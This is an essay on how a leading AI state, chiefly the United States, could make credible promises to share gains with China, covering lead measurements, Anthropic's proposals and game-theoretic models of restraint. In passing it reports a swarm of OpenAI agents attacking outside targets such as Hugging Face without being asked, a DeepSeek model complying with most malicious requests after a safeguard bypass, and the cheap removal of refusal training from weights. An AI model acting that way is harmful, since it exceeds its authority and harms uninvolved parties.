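# How much of an AI lead a leading state should give up to make its promise to share credible

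## What a lead in AI is, and why a promise to share it is hard to believe

Artificial intelligence (AI) may give the state that leads in it far more wealth and military strength than any other state has. Before then, the leader can promise to share the gains and leave other countries secure, but its rivals know that nothing could later force it to keep its word. If the leader keeps its full lead, nobody will believe the promise. It can make the promise more believable by giving up some of the lead beforehand, but doing so makes it less secure.

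How much of its lead a state should give up depends largely on what its rival would do. If the rival believes the promise to share, it may acquiesce, meaning that it does not attack, sabotage or race while the leader moves ahead; otherwise, it may strike early. The usual example is the United States and China, because American companies build the most capable AI systems and Chinese companies come next, but the reasoning applies to any leader and rival.

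### The commitment problem

War is puzzling if both sides are rational, since fighting destroys things they could have divided. In a 1995 paper, the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why states fight anyway. They may misjudge each other's strength, because each side has private information and a motive to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war but already know that one of them will later be strong enough to break it. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both reasons to AI and puts more weight on the second. He illustrates the commitment problem with Ukraine, which might accept some loss of territory in return for a ceasefire but cannot be sure, without security guarantees, that Russia would not take more a few years later.

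A two-stage example with invented numbers shows why a promise to share is hard to believe. Suppose the gains from AI are worth 100. At stage one the rival can still do damage. If it attacks, the fighting destroys 25, the rival ends up with 30 and the leader with 45. The leader offers the rival 40 at stage two if it stays quiet, which would leave the leader with 60. Both would do better than if they fought. But by stage two the leader is dominant and gains nothing by handing over the 40. If the rival expects to end up with only 5, it attacks at stage one to get 30 instead. The leader's sincerity doesn't help much, because the rival cannot observe it and a different government may be in office by stage two.

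Now suppose the leader gives something up at stage one, so that the rival can still keep 35 at stage two whatever the leader wants by then. The rival then no longer does better by attacking. The leader has made a credible commitment, a promise the other side believes because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible. The example may make the policy look better than it is, because a real concession might let the rival take much more than 35.

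States do make bargains under milder versions of this problem. A country that breaks a treaty risks losing trade and military cooperation, and that risk is often enough to make it comply. AI could remove this deterrent by giving one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position. Delaney mentions three routes to such an advantage. The leader's economy might outgrow the rest of the world's, it might invent and deploy new weapons, or it might undermine other states' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

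People disagree about whether AI could do this. Delaney thinks it more than 50% likely that a country which alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, would then gain a decisive strategic advantage. A commenter on his essay who had also looked into the question put the chance below 10%, arguing that almost none of the capabilities people imagine would reliably disable a nuclear deterrent and that there are possible defences against drone swarms. Another commenter expected military uses to arrive gradually, more like the spread of computers through armed forces than like the atomic bomb. These are personal judgements, but the difference between them matters a lot because a leader that still fears retaliation has something to lose by breaking its word. The smaller the advantage AI can confer, the less the leader needs to give up to be believed. A rival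 that doubts such an advantage is possible also has much less reason to attack.

### How large the lead is

Analysts usually state the lead in months. They combine many tests into one index of capability, take the best Chinese model, and count how many months earlier an American model reached the same score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

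The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), got a similar answer when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Its method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to the results gives each model a single score. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1260, which means that the American model had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, a model some eight months older.

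On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind. In its technical paper, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes, DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing results and included some non-public ones, which a developer cannot easily train for.

On other measures the gap looks almost closed. Stanford University's AI Index put the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst found a 3% gap on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which the best American model scored 83.4 and the best Chinese one 81.1 (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). The size of such a gap depends heavily on how hard the test is, because two models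 that both score near the top of a scale can still differ greatly in what they can do. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 by 100% to 97% on one mathematics contest but by 78% to 44% on an unpublished programming test.

The most recent estimates suggest that the gap is stable or growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that tighter controls could widen the gap to nine months. The nine-month figure needs some care because it starts from an estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download, rather than for Chinese models. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. People confuse the two gaps because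 Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models. For the same reason, the four-month figure may hint at a shorter Chinese lag in 2026 than the seven-month average, but the two averages cover different periods and different sets of models.

Measuring the lead in months also has limits. "Seven months behind" means that American models reached China's present level seven months ago, but China could take more or less time than that to reach America's present level. The count also starts from public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. An index of model capability also leaves out China's main aims. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*,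 told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about cheap models, wide adoption and robots than about the most capable system.

The lead looks far larger when measured by computing power, or compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner rather than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out capacity rented abroad and smuggled chips, and Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute.

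A large lead in compute produces a fairly modest lead in capability. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the top US companies have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese counterparts. Past trends suggest that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The think tank estimates that roughly half of that lead is lost to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Ideas also spread when researchers gossip, change jobs or rebuild what they have read about. For example, Epoch AI describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. We also can't infer a country's share of frontier training from its share of compute, because, as Epoch AI notes, much of the world's AI compute goes to other uses.

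Another way to measure a lead is by how long a task a model can finish, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The closest comparison of American and Chinese models covers only hacking. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested models on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't translate directly into success against a real target. But it is a useful correction to Moonshot's own tests, on which Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 cases out of 35, according to scaling01's count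 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

A rival government sees even less. Satellites can find data centres, as Delaney points out, but they can't show which algorithms run inside them. That uncertainty makes it harder for the two sides to agree on what a fair bargain would be.

Even a perfect measurement of the lead would not show how much of it a state could spare. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies on offer that Washington in practice always prefers a larger lead. If so, American officials will probably regard any sacrifice as too large, whatever the index shows.

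### Three ways to give up part of a lead

A sacrifice here means any part of its lead that the leader gives up before it becomes dominant so that others believe its promise. The leader can do this by slowing down, or by transferring or pledging part of its lead.

Slowing means delaying one's own progress, for instance by capping the compute that companies may spend on developing new models. It gives the rival no new capability, so the lead shrinks only if the rival keeps advancing, and the rival may slow down too. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work, and a slower leader gives them less to follow. If American companies kept developing at full speed and only delayed each release by six more months, China would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the true gap might hardly change. That would suit a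 leader worried about its security, but it would do almost nothing to reassure a rival, because the leader would have given nothing up.

Transferring means giving AI capability to the rival. The clearest example is giving it the weights of an advanced model, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that the rival can run and modify the model on its own machines. Exporting advanced chips has a similar effect, whatever the motive. Transferring strengthens the rival directly, and the leader cannot take weights back.

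With pledging, the leader places its own assets where others can seize or block them. It might deposit a very large sum with a neutral third party, to be paid to the rival if the leader breaks its promise. The rival is strengthened only if that happens. But the pledge may not bind the leader once it is dominant. A state that AI has made enormously rich may not miss the money, and one with a decisive strategic advantage could perhaps take back by force a data centre it had built on foreign soil.

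### Sharing benefits and sharing power

What the leader promises to share matters as much as what it gives up beforehand. Benefit-sharing gives other states income or services from AI, such as a share of profits, new medicines, or monitored use of a model that the leader hosts, without changing the balance of power much. Power-sharing gives them capability or control that strengthens them against the leader, such as model weights, military technology, or a veto over how the leader develops and uses its most advanced systems. The line between the two is blurry, because a large enough irrevocable payment would also give the recipients a good deal of power.

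*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) sorts the options by what is shared. Sharing the resources for AI development, such as compute and expertise, helps recipients build their own capability, but it may also spread dangerous technology and slow the leader's progress. Sharing access to finished systems is easier to arrange, but it can leave the recipient dependent on a supplier that may use the dependence as leverage. Sharing financial proceeds gives recipients the most freedom to choose what to spend on, though it may do little for a country that wants to take part in developing the technology.

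Money or cheap access to AI might be enough for a poor country with no AI programme of its own. But if China stopped its most advanced work in return for a share of American profits, it would give up the means to protect itself for a payment that the United States could later cancel. The size of the payment hardly matters to a government that fears for its survival. Defensive technology, such as protection against cyberattacks or engineered diseases, might reassure China more than money would and threaten the United States less than weapons would. But even defences can shift the balance of power, since a good enough missile shield in China's hands would weaken the American nuclear deterrent.

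In the two-stage example, a promised income is part of the 40 that the leader can withhold once it is dominant. Power-sharing raises the 5 that the rival can expect without relying on the leader's goodwill. For the same reason, it leaves the leader more exposed if the rival breaks the bargain.

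## The case for keeping the whole lead and sharing later

If any real concession leaves the leader vulnerable, the simplest policy is to make none. The leader keeps its whole lead, widens it if it can, and settles terms with its rivals once they can no longer hope to catch up. Dario Amodei and his company, Anthropic, have made the fullest case for this policy, and much of American strategy rests on similar reasoning.

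If the leader keeps its whole lead, the rival has to trust it to share later, but if the leader gives up part of its lead, it has to trust the rival not to exploit the concession. Supporters of keeping the whole lead think a democracy should not take that risk for the sake of an authoritarian state. They also expect a large lead to make agreement easier, since a rival that might still win has little reason to accept limits. A leader that is well ahead can also pause to make its systems safe without the rival overtaking it.

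### The offers of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an early version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected superintelligence within the decade and wanted the United States and its allies to get there with a healthy lead. He argued that a lead of a year or two would leave room to pause for safety work, unlike a lead of a month or two. He would approach China only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would then receive a promise of non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on who may build the technology. He favored making an offer partly because China, if it faced certain defeat, might otherwise try to sabotage or attack the American effort.

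Amodei proposed something similar that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but he addressed the offer to the world at large. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the central passage, in which the coalition combines "robust military superiority (the stick)" with a share in the benefits of AI (the carrot). The coalition would share these benefits with a growing group of countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. The remaining adversaries would eventually prefer the same bargain to competing with a stronger opponent.

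The two offers would look quite different to the Chinese government. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference at least addresses its survival. Amodei's coalition would also use AI to defeat censorship in autocracies and so help democratise them. The Communist Party would therefore be accepting a threat to its rule along with the medicines and economic growth. Many Chinese citizens might welcome that bargain, but the Party would decide whether to accept it.

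In both essays, the rival gets its share after it has lost, and the leader gives up nothing beforehand. Aschenbrenner would wait until victory was clear, and Amodei wanted a clear advantage, even if temporary. Neither said how large a lead the United States would need before it had to start sharing.

Soon afterwards, the physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's political preferences. His main worry was that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, so the winner of the race might lose control of what it had built.

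### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

By May 2026 the idea had become a policy programme. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two versions of the year 2028. The company expects AI to have reached the level of what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by then. He explained the phrase to ChinaTalk as 10 million people suddenly arriving, each good enough to win a Nobel Prize in any field.

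In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, while Chinese companies sell to only a few autocracies. The lead attracts allies and talented researchers, who help extend it. The lead also gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition.

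In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies have smuggled in American chips, rented them in data centres abroad, and distilled American models. China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, so even slightly weaker models shift the balance of power in its favour. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate systems across poorer countries, and Chinese hackers gain access to more of the infrastructure other countries depend on.

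Anthropic wants the US government to close the routes by which Chinese companies keep up. It asks for tighter controls on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, a law that makes unauthorised distillation clearly illegal, and support for exports of American AI. In testimony to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

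Anthropic has good evidence that a shortage of compute holds China back. It cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and a study that estimated stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. But a lead of 12 to 24 months is a stronger claim. ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months fits only the bottom of that range, and it assumes that China cannot follow American work at all, which no export control could achieve. The top of the range seems to require the lead to grow as better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Anthropic expects this, though the strength of the effect is hard to predict.

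*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the ChinAI newsletter, compares the company's position to religious dogma and accuses it of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. That seems too harsh about chip controls, because Anthropic does address the objection that they push China to innovate and build its own supply. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what it recommends, since cheap Chinese models compete with its own. That is a reason to check its estimates against other people's, though it doesn't make its argument wrong.

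The paper's second argument for a large lead is that a close race undermines safety, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

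Those figures are a reason to prefer that American companies be ahead, but they don't show that these companies become more careful as their lead grows. The American lead averaged seven months from 2023 onwards, and during that time the leading American companies raced each other. A national lead provides time for safety work only if the companies that share the lead agree to use the time that way.

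Anthropic supports expert talks with China about AI safety and says their prospects are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It calls a lead a fundamental prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. The paper offers little evidence for either claim, and the incentive offered in 2024 is largely missing, since the paper promises China no share of the gains. Anthropic also rejects the image of a race with a finish line and describes an ongoing contest instead. That may well be more realistic, but it leaves a policy of sharing later without a date.

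### Slowing down while staying ahead

At the start of 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wanted limited rules for the time being and thought that anything much stronger should wait for better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September he believed he had that evidence, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face.

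He proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and claimed that companies could have this time without sacrificing the American lead.

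The way to do both is to slow China as well. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling, unauthorised distillation and the remote use of foreign data centres. In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He backed three export-control bills and argued that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the latter point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

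*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, objects that the plan requires the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims are in tension, but both are possible if the controls slow China by more than the United States slows itself.

A company that gives up a large share of its compute may lose less ground than one might expect because, as ChinaTalk points out, each further step in capability requires a multiple of the compute used for the last one. Suppose the top American companies have 16 times the compute of their Chinese counterparts, which is four doublings. If they stopped using half of it to develop new models, they would still be three doublings ahead. If the lead in months is proportional to the number of doublings, they would keep about three quarters of the part of the lead that comes from compute. This rough calculation leaves out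 everything that China gains by following American work.

Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes that the United States has a tenfold advantage in compute, and estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates have asked for would set it back perhaps 1 to 2% in the race. Pacing would set it back more. But if these estimates are even roughly right, the United States could slow down without China's agreement and still keep first place.

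The plan is much weaker as an offer to China, because Amodei's measures are meant to keep the lead from shrinking. The New Indian Express describes four rising levels of coordination with China in the September essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. If both countries slowed by the same amount, China would remain as far behind as before and would have given up its chance of catching up. The newspaper counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

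The Chinese government's reaction was hostile, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Chinese officials would probably complain about export controls whatever they privately thought of the plan, so their words are weak evidence of what they would accept. Still, an American reader would probably share some of the suspicion if a Chinese company that was seven months ahead proposed the same plan.

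Tone may be one obstacle to cooperation with China. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Falcucci accepts that the case for export controls may be sound. But he doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and he cites a study which found that harsh descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats.

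However, a large American lead doesn't rule out agreement with China. China was clearly behind when, soon after the essay appeared, the two countries agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But a hotline doesn't require either side to give up any capability, so the agreement is little evidence of whether China would accept limits on its own development.

### What Washington says about the lead

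American officials committed to a maximal lead before Anthropic did. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips, and that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. Export controls on chips followed within weeks. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this policy of containment came partly from a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance.

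The Trump administration has kept the aim of leading in AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 quotes the president calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump dismissed Amodei's call to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. The aim has support in both parties. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, assumed that legislators agree that national security requires the United States to lead in AI.

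In practice the policy has been looser. NDTV reports that Trump has been open to selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and has held back from harsher action against smuggling and distillation. One reason is that China can restrict exports of rare earths, the metals that go into missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also told NDTV that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. A state well ahead in AI can therefore still have to bargain with a rival that is strong in something else, which the usual claim about negotiating from strength tends to leave out.

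Washington has adopted only the first half of the proposal. The Action Plan promotes exports of American AI to allies and partners but includes no promise to China. Officials who say publicly that the winner's position will be irreversible also imply to China that nobody could hold the winner to a promise.

### Whether a dominant leader would share

Sharing later runs straight into the commitment problem, since the promise falls due only when the leader no longer needs anything in return. In the two-stage example, the rival gets 30 by attacking, 40 if the leader keeps its promise and 5 if the leader breaks it. Let *q* be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the leader will keep its word. The rival stays quiet if

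40*q* + 5(1 − *q*) ≥ 30,

which means that *q* has to be at least 71%. Making the offer more generous helps only up to a point. The leader would get 45 from a fight, so it would never offer more than 55, and even then the rival would need to put the chance at 50% or higher. It is hard to see China having that much confidence in a succession of American governments, and harder still if the United States has given up nothing to earn it.

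Even a dominant state wants a stable world, but this is probably a reason for it to share only a modest amount. A humiliated China could still carry out sabotage, refuse to trade or shelter terrorists, and the United States might prefer to give it something in return for cooperation. If a hostile rival would leave the dominant leader 10 worse off, the leader would hand over up to 10 to avoid this. The rival would then end up with at most 15, half of what it could get by attacking earlier. If the rival could credibly threaten more damage than that, the leader would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

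Reputation gives the leader another reason to keep its word. If the United States cheated China, other countries might wonder whether it would cheat them too. Anthropic's first scenario depends on allies. The companies that make the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so their governments have real influence for now. They probably wouldn't use it on China's behalf, since some of them fear China more than they fear American bad faith and might be relieved to see the promise broken. The leader would also need allies less as its AI learned to do what their industries do.

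Abundance is a better argument for sharing later. If AI makes the leader ten times richer than the example assumes, it could give the rival 400 out of 1,000 and keep 600, and a leader with even a little goodwill might do so. The rival would also need far less trust if an attack still brought it only 30, because a chance of about 6% that the leader would share would be enough to deter it. But a rival that attacks to stay in the race hopes to share in the abundance through its own AI, so the value of attacking may grow tenfold as well. In that case, the chance would have to be about 75%.

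If AI made the United States very rich, giving China medicines or a steady income would cost almost nothing, and it seems fairly likely that the United States would provide some of both. But China would care more about the promise to share power, and any capability that let China protect itself would still reduce American superiority, however rich both countries became.

Supporters can answer that China doesn't have to believe the promise. If the American lead were so large that an attack would bring China 4 rather than 30, China would accept even the 5, because it would have no better option. Whatever the United States then chose to share would be a gift. The policy therefore works best once China has no good options left. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage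 that Amodei wants. The danger is greatest in the months or years before the United States has that advantage, when China can see it coming and an attack is still worth more than 5. Aschenbrenner's offer was meant for this period, but it too depends on China trusting a state that will soon be free to change its mind.

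## The case for keeping the lead and binding its use

A leader could keep its lead but give up some of its freedom to use it. It would keep building the most capable AI, but would first ensure that using that AI to threaten other states' survival would harm its own interests, or even be impossible. Patell and Guest (2026) set out this middle view in detail in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They call the policy "restraint" and ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would stick to this policy even if it later gained a decisive strategic advantage.

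The aim is to protect the United States, not to benefit its rivals. A preventive war with China would probably be extremely damaging even if the United States won, so it may be worth giving up the option of crushing China to make that war less likely. Washington did something similar during the Cold War, when it at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. Patell and Guest claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other policies, such as keeping AI capabilities balanced between countries.

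A promise of restraint faces the same two problems as a promise to share. Patell and Guest call them the power shift problem (today's penalties may mean little to a state once it is dominant) and the type shift problem (the leader's intentions may change). They add that the prospect of so much power could change the people in office.

### Which costs bind a leader

Patell and Guest adapt a game that Fearon devised to study how states signal their intentions. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It chooses a signal of size *m*. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack, which would make each side lose *c*. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader becomes dominant and decides whether to exploit its dominance. If it does, an aggressive leader gains *G*, a restrained leader gains nothing, and the rival loses *L*, which is more than *c*.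 If it doesn't, both sides get zero.

Suppose the signal is a penalty that the leader pays only if it exploits the rival. Political scientists call this tying hands. Once dominant, an aggressive leader compares *G* − *m* with zero, so it holds back only if

*m* ≥ *G*.

The penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from dominance. If it is, both kinds of leader will agree to the penalty and keep their word, and the rival can safely stay quiet even though it never learns which kind of leader it faces.

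Now suppose the leader pays a sunk cost *m* up front, for instance by financing a huge aid programme. Once dominant, an aggressive leader compares *G* − *m* from exploiting the rival with −*m* from holding back. The payment cancels out, so the leader exploits the rival just as it would have without paying. Nor does paying prove that the leader is restrained. A restrained leader will pay at most *c* to avoid a war, while an aggressive one will pay up to *c* + *G*, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. Any price that deters the aggressive leader therefore deters the restrained one too. Spreading the payments over many years doesn't help if the leader owes them whatever it does.

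This result depends on an aggressive leader having more to gain from peace than a restrained one. A sunk cost could still show good faith if it were easier for a restrained leader to bear, as concessions can be in Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance. Another assumption of the game is that the leader is certain to become dominant and could then exploit the rival at almost no risk.

Patell and Guest find one case in which the signal does separate the two kinds of leader. An aggressive leader may worry that if it holds back, the rival will build powerful AI of its own and overtake it. If the loss it attaches to that worry, *r*, is at least *c*, and the penalty for exploitation is at least *G* + *c*, an aggressive leader would rather have a war now than accept the penalty. Only a restrained leader then accepts it, so the rival can tell which kind it faces. This requires a government that would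 rather fight today than risk facing an equal later, and it makes the necessary penalty even larger. Sunk costs still don't separate the two kinds, because a leader that has incurred one can still exploit the rival and so avoid the worry.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the form of the sacrifice matters. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 50 by exploiting its rival and lose 15 from a war. As a pledge, it places 5 in escrow with a third party. AI then makes dominance ten times as valuable.

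| Sacrifice | Gain from dominance | Result if the leader exploits | Result if it holds back | Does it hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow of 5 | 50 | 45 | 0 | No |
| Escrow of 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | Just |
| 60 paid at once | 50 | −10 | −60 | No |
| Escrow of 5 | 500 | 495 | 0 | No |
| Escrow of 50 | 500 | 450 | 0 | No |

The escrow of 5 covers a tenth of what the leader could gain by breaking its promise at first, and a hundredth later. An escrow of 50 would have been enough at first, and the leader would have got it all back by keeping its word. Giving up 60 at once is a larger sacrifice but leaves the rival no safer. An aggressive leader might even be the only kind willing to give up that much, since it could then gain 50 by breaking its promise and end up 10 worse off, which it would prefer to losing 15 in a war. A restrained leader would give up no more than 15.

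How a sacrifice changes the leader's later incentives therefore matters more than how large it is. This is a particular problem for slowing down. If the United States delays its progress by six months and still becomes dominant, it is as free to exploit China as it would have been without the delay. The delay reassures China only if it changes what the United States can do afterwards, for example by letting China catch up.

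### Measures that give up little capability

The leader can pursue diplomacy without giving up any of its lead. Regular talks would give China some evidence of what American officials want and draw attention to uses of AI that help both countries, such as eradicating diseases. Washington could also learn whether China believes its assurances, and renew them when a new government takes office. But private assurances require no sacrifice, so an aggressive government would give the same ones.

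A public promise also puts the leading state's reputation at stake, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough to make it keep the promise once it no longer needs other countries. American voters also may not punish a president for cheating a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. There would probably still be some penalty, since the United States might prefer admiration and peaceful growth to ruling as a tyrant.

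Washington's other plans can also weaken its assurances. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends opening diplomatic channels with China about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In the same list, it also recommends an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. Each may make sense for the United States, but Chinese officials would probably pay more attention to the last two than to the talks.

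Washington could also ask AI developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. The United States already promised in the UN Charter to respect sovereignty. The rule would reduce capability very little, and Patell and Guest think it would have some value as a signal even if officials could easily get around it.

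The government could quite easily get around limits on use that are trained into a model. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests, so the government could keep an unrestricted copy. The government may also resist such limits from the start. According to Foreign Policy (2026), autonomous weapons were one of the issues in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

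A much stronger version, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would ensure that no American AI could ever help destroy another state. It would completely reassure a rival that believed it. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. China would also have to check the systems it knew about and rule out secret ones, which might mean tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States. Even a model that refused to design weapons could do ordinary research that led to them, or help build a successor without the rule. If every generation were made to refuse to build such a successor, a mistake in the first model would be hard to correct.

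The leader would also give up much more under the guarantee than under the written rule. A model that refused all research with possible military uses would refuse a lot of useful science, so the leader would lose much of the lead's value. Special chips that limit what an AI system can do might help with checking, but their designers think they could take several years to develop.

Any such check depends on what the American government knows about its own companies. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, from the American research organisation RAND, uses a game in which two states first choose how closely to oversee their AI industries and then decide repeatedly whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that can't see what its own industry is doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying. A promise that covered only the Pentagon would also probably not satisfy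 China. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power.

The remaining measures that require little sacrifice concern who in Washington would know about an attack and could object to it. New weapons designed with AI might fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's protections for its most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these programmes and inform only a few members of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest banning such waivers for weapons derived from AI and stating that the United States would use these weapons only in response to aggression. They admit that this statement could alarm rivals by suggesting such weapons were coming.

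Congress could also reclaim some of its power over war. The Constitution requires its approval for war, but presidents have often used limited force without it. They then report to Congress within 48 hours and are supposed to stop within 60 days unless it approves. In 2011 the Obama administration claimed that the deadline didn't apply to air strikes in Libya because they did not count as "hostilities". A first strike, a surprise attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, could be over long before any such deadline.

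A duty to consult Congress beforehand would help, but its wording could leave out attacks by AI-enabled weapons. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-enabled weapons might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Covert action leaves another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances a president can inform only eight members of Congress and withhold the information from the rest indefinitely. Congress passed neither the 2014 bill nor two later bills to reform war powers.

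Under these reforms, the United States would give up some secrecy and speed but hardly any capability. The reforms would restrain a president acting alone more than a country that had become aggressive as a whole, since Congress could approve an attack or repeal the law. But repealing a law takes time and happens in public, so China would at least get some warning.

### Measures that put the lead itself at risk

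If those measures aren't enough, the leader would have to expose something it values. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today, and that it's far from obvious that it should. They are considering a future in which war looks much closer.

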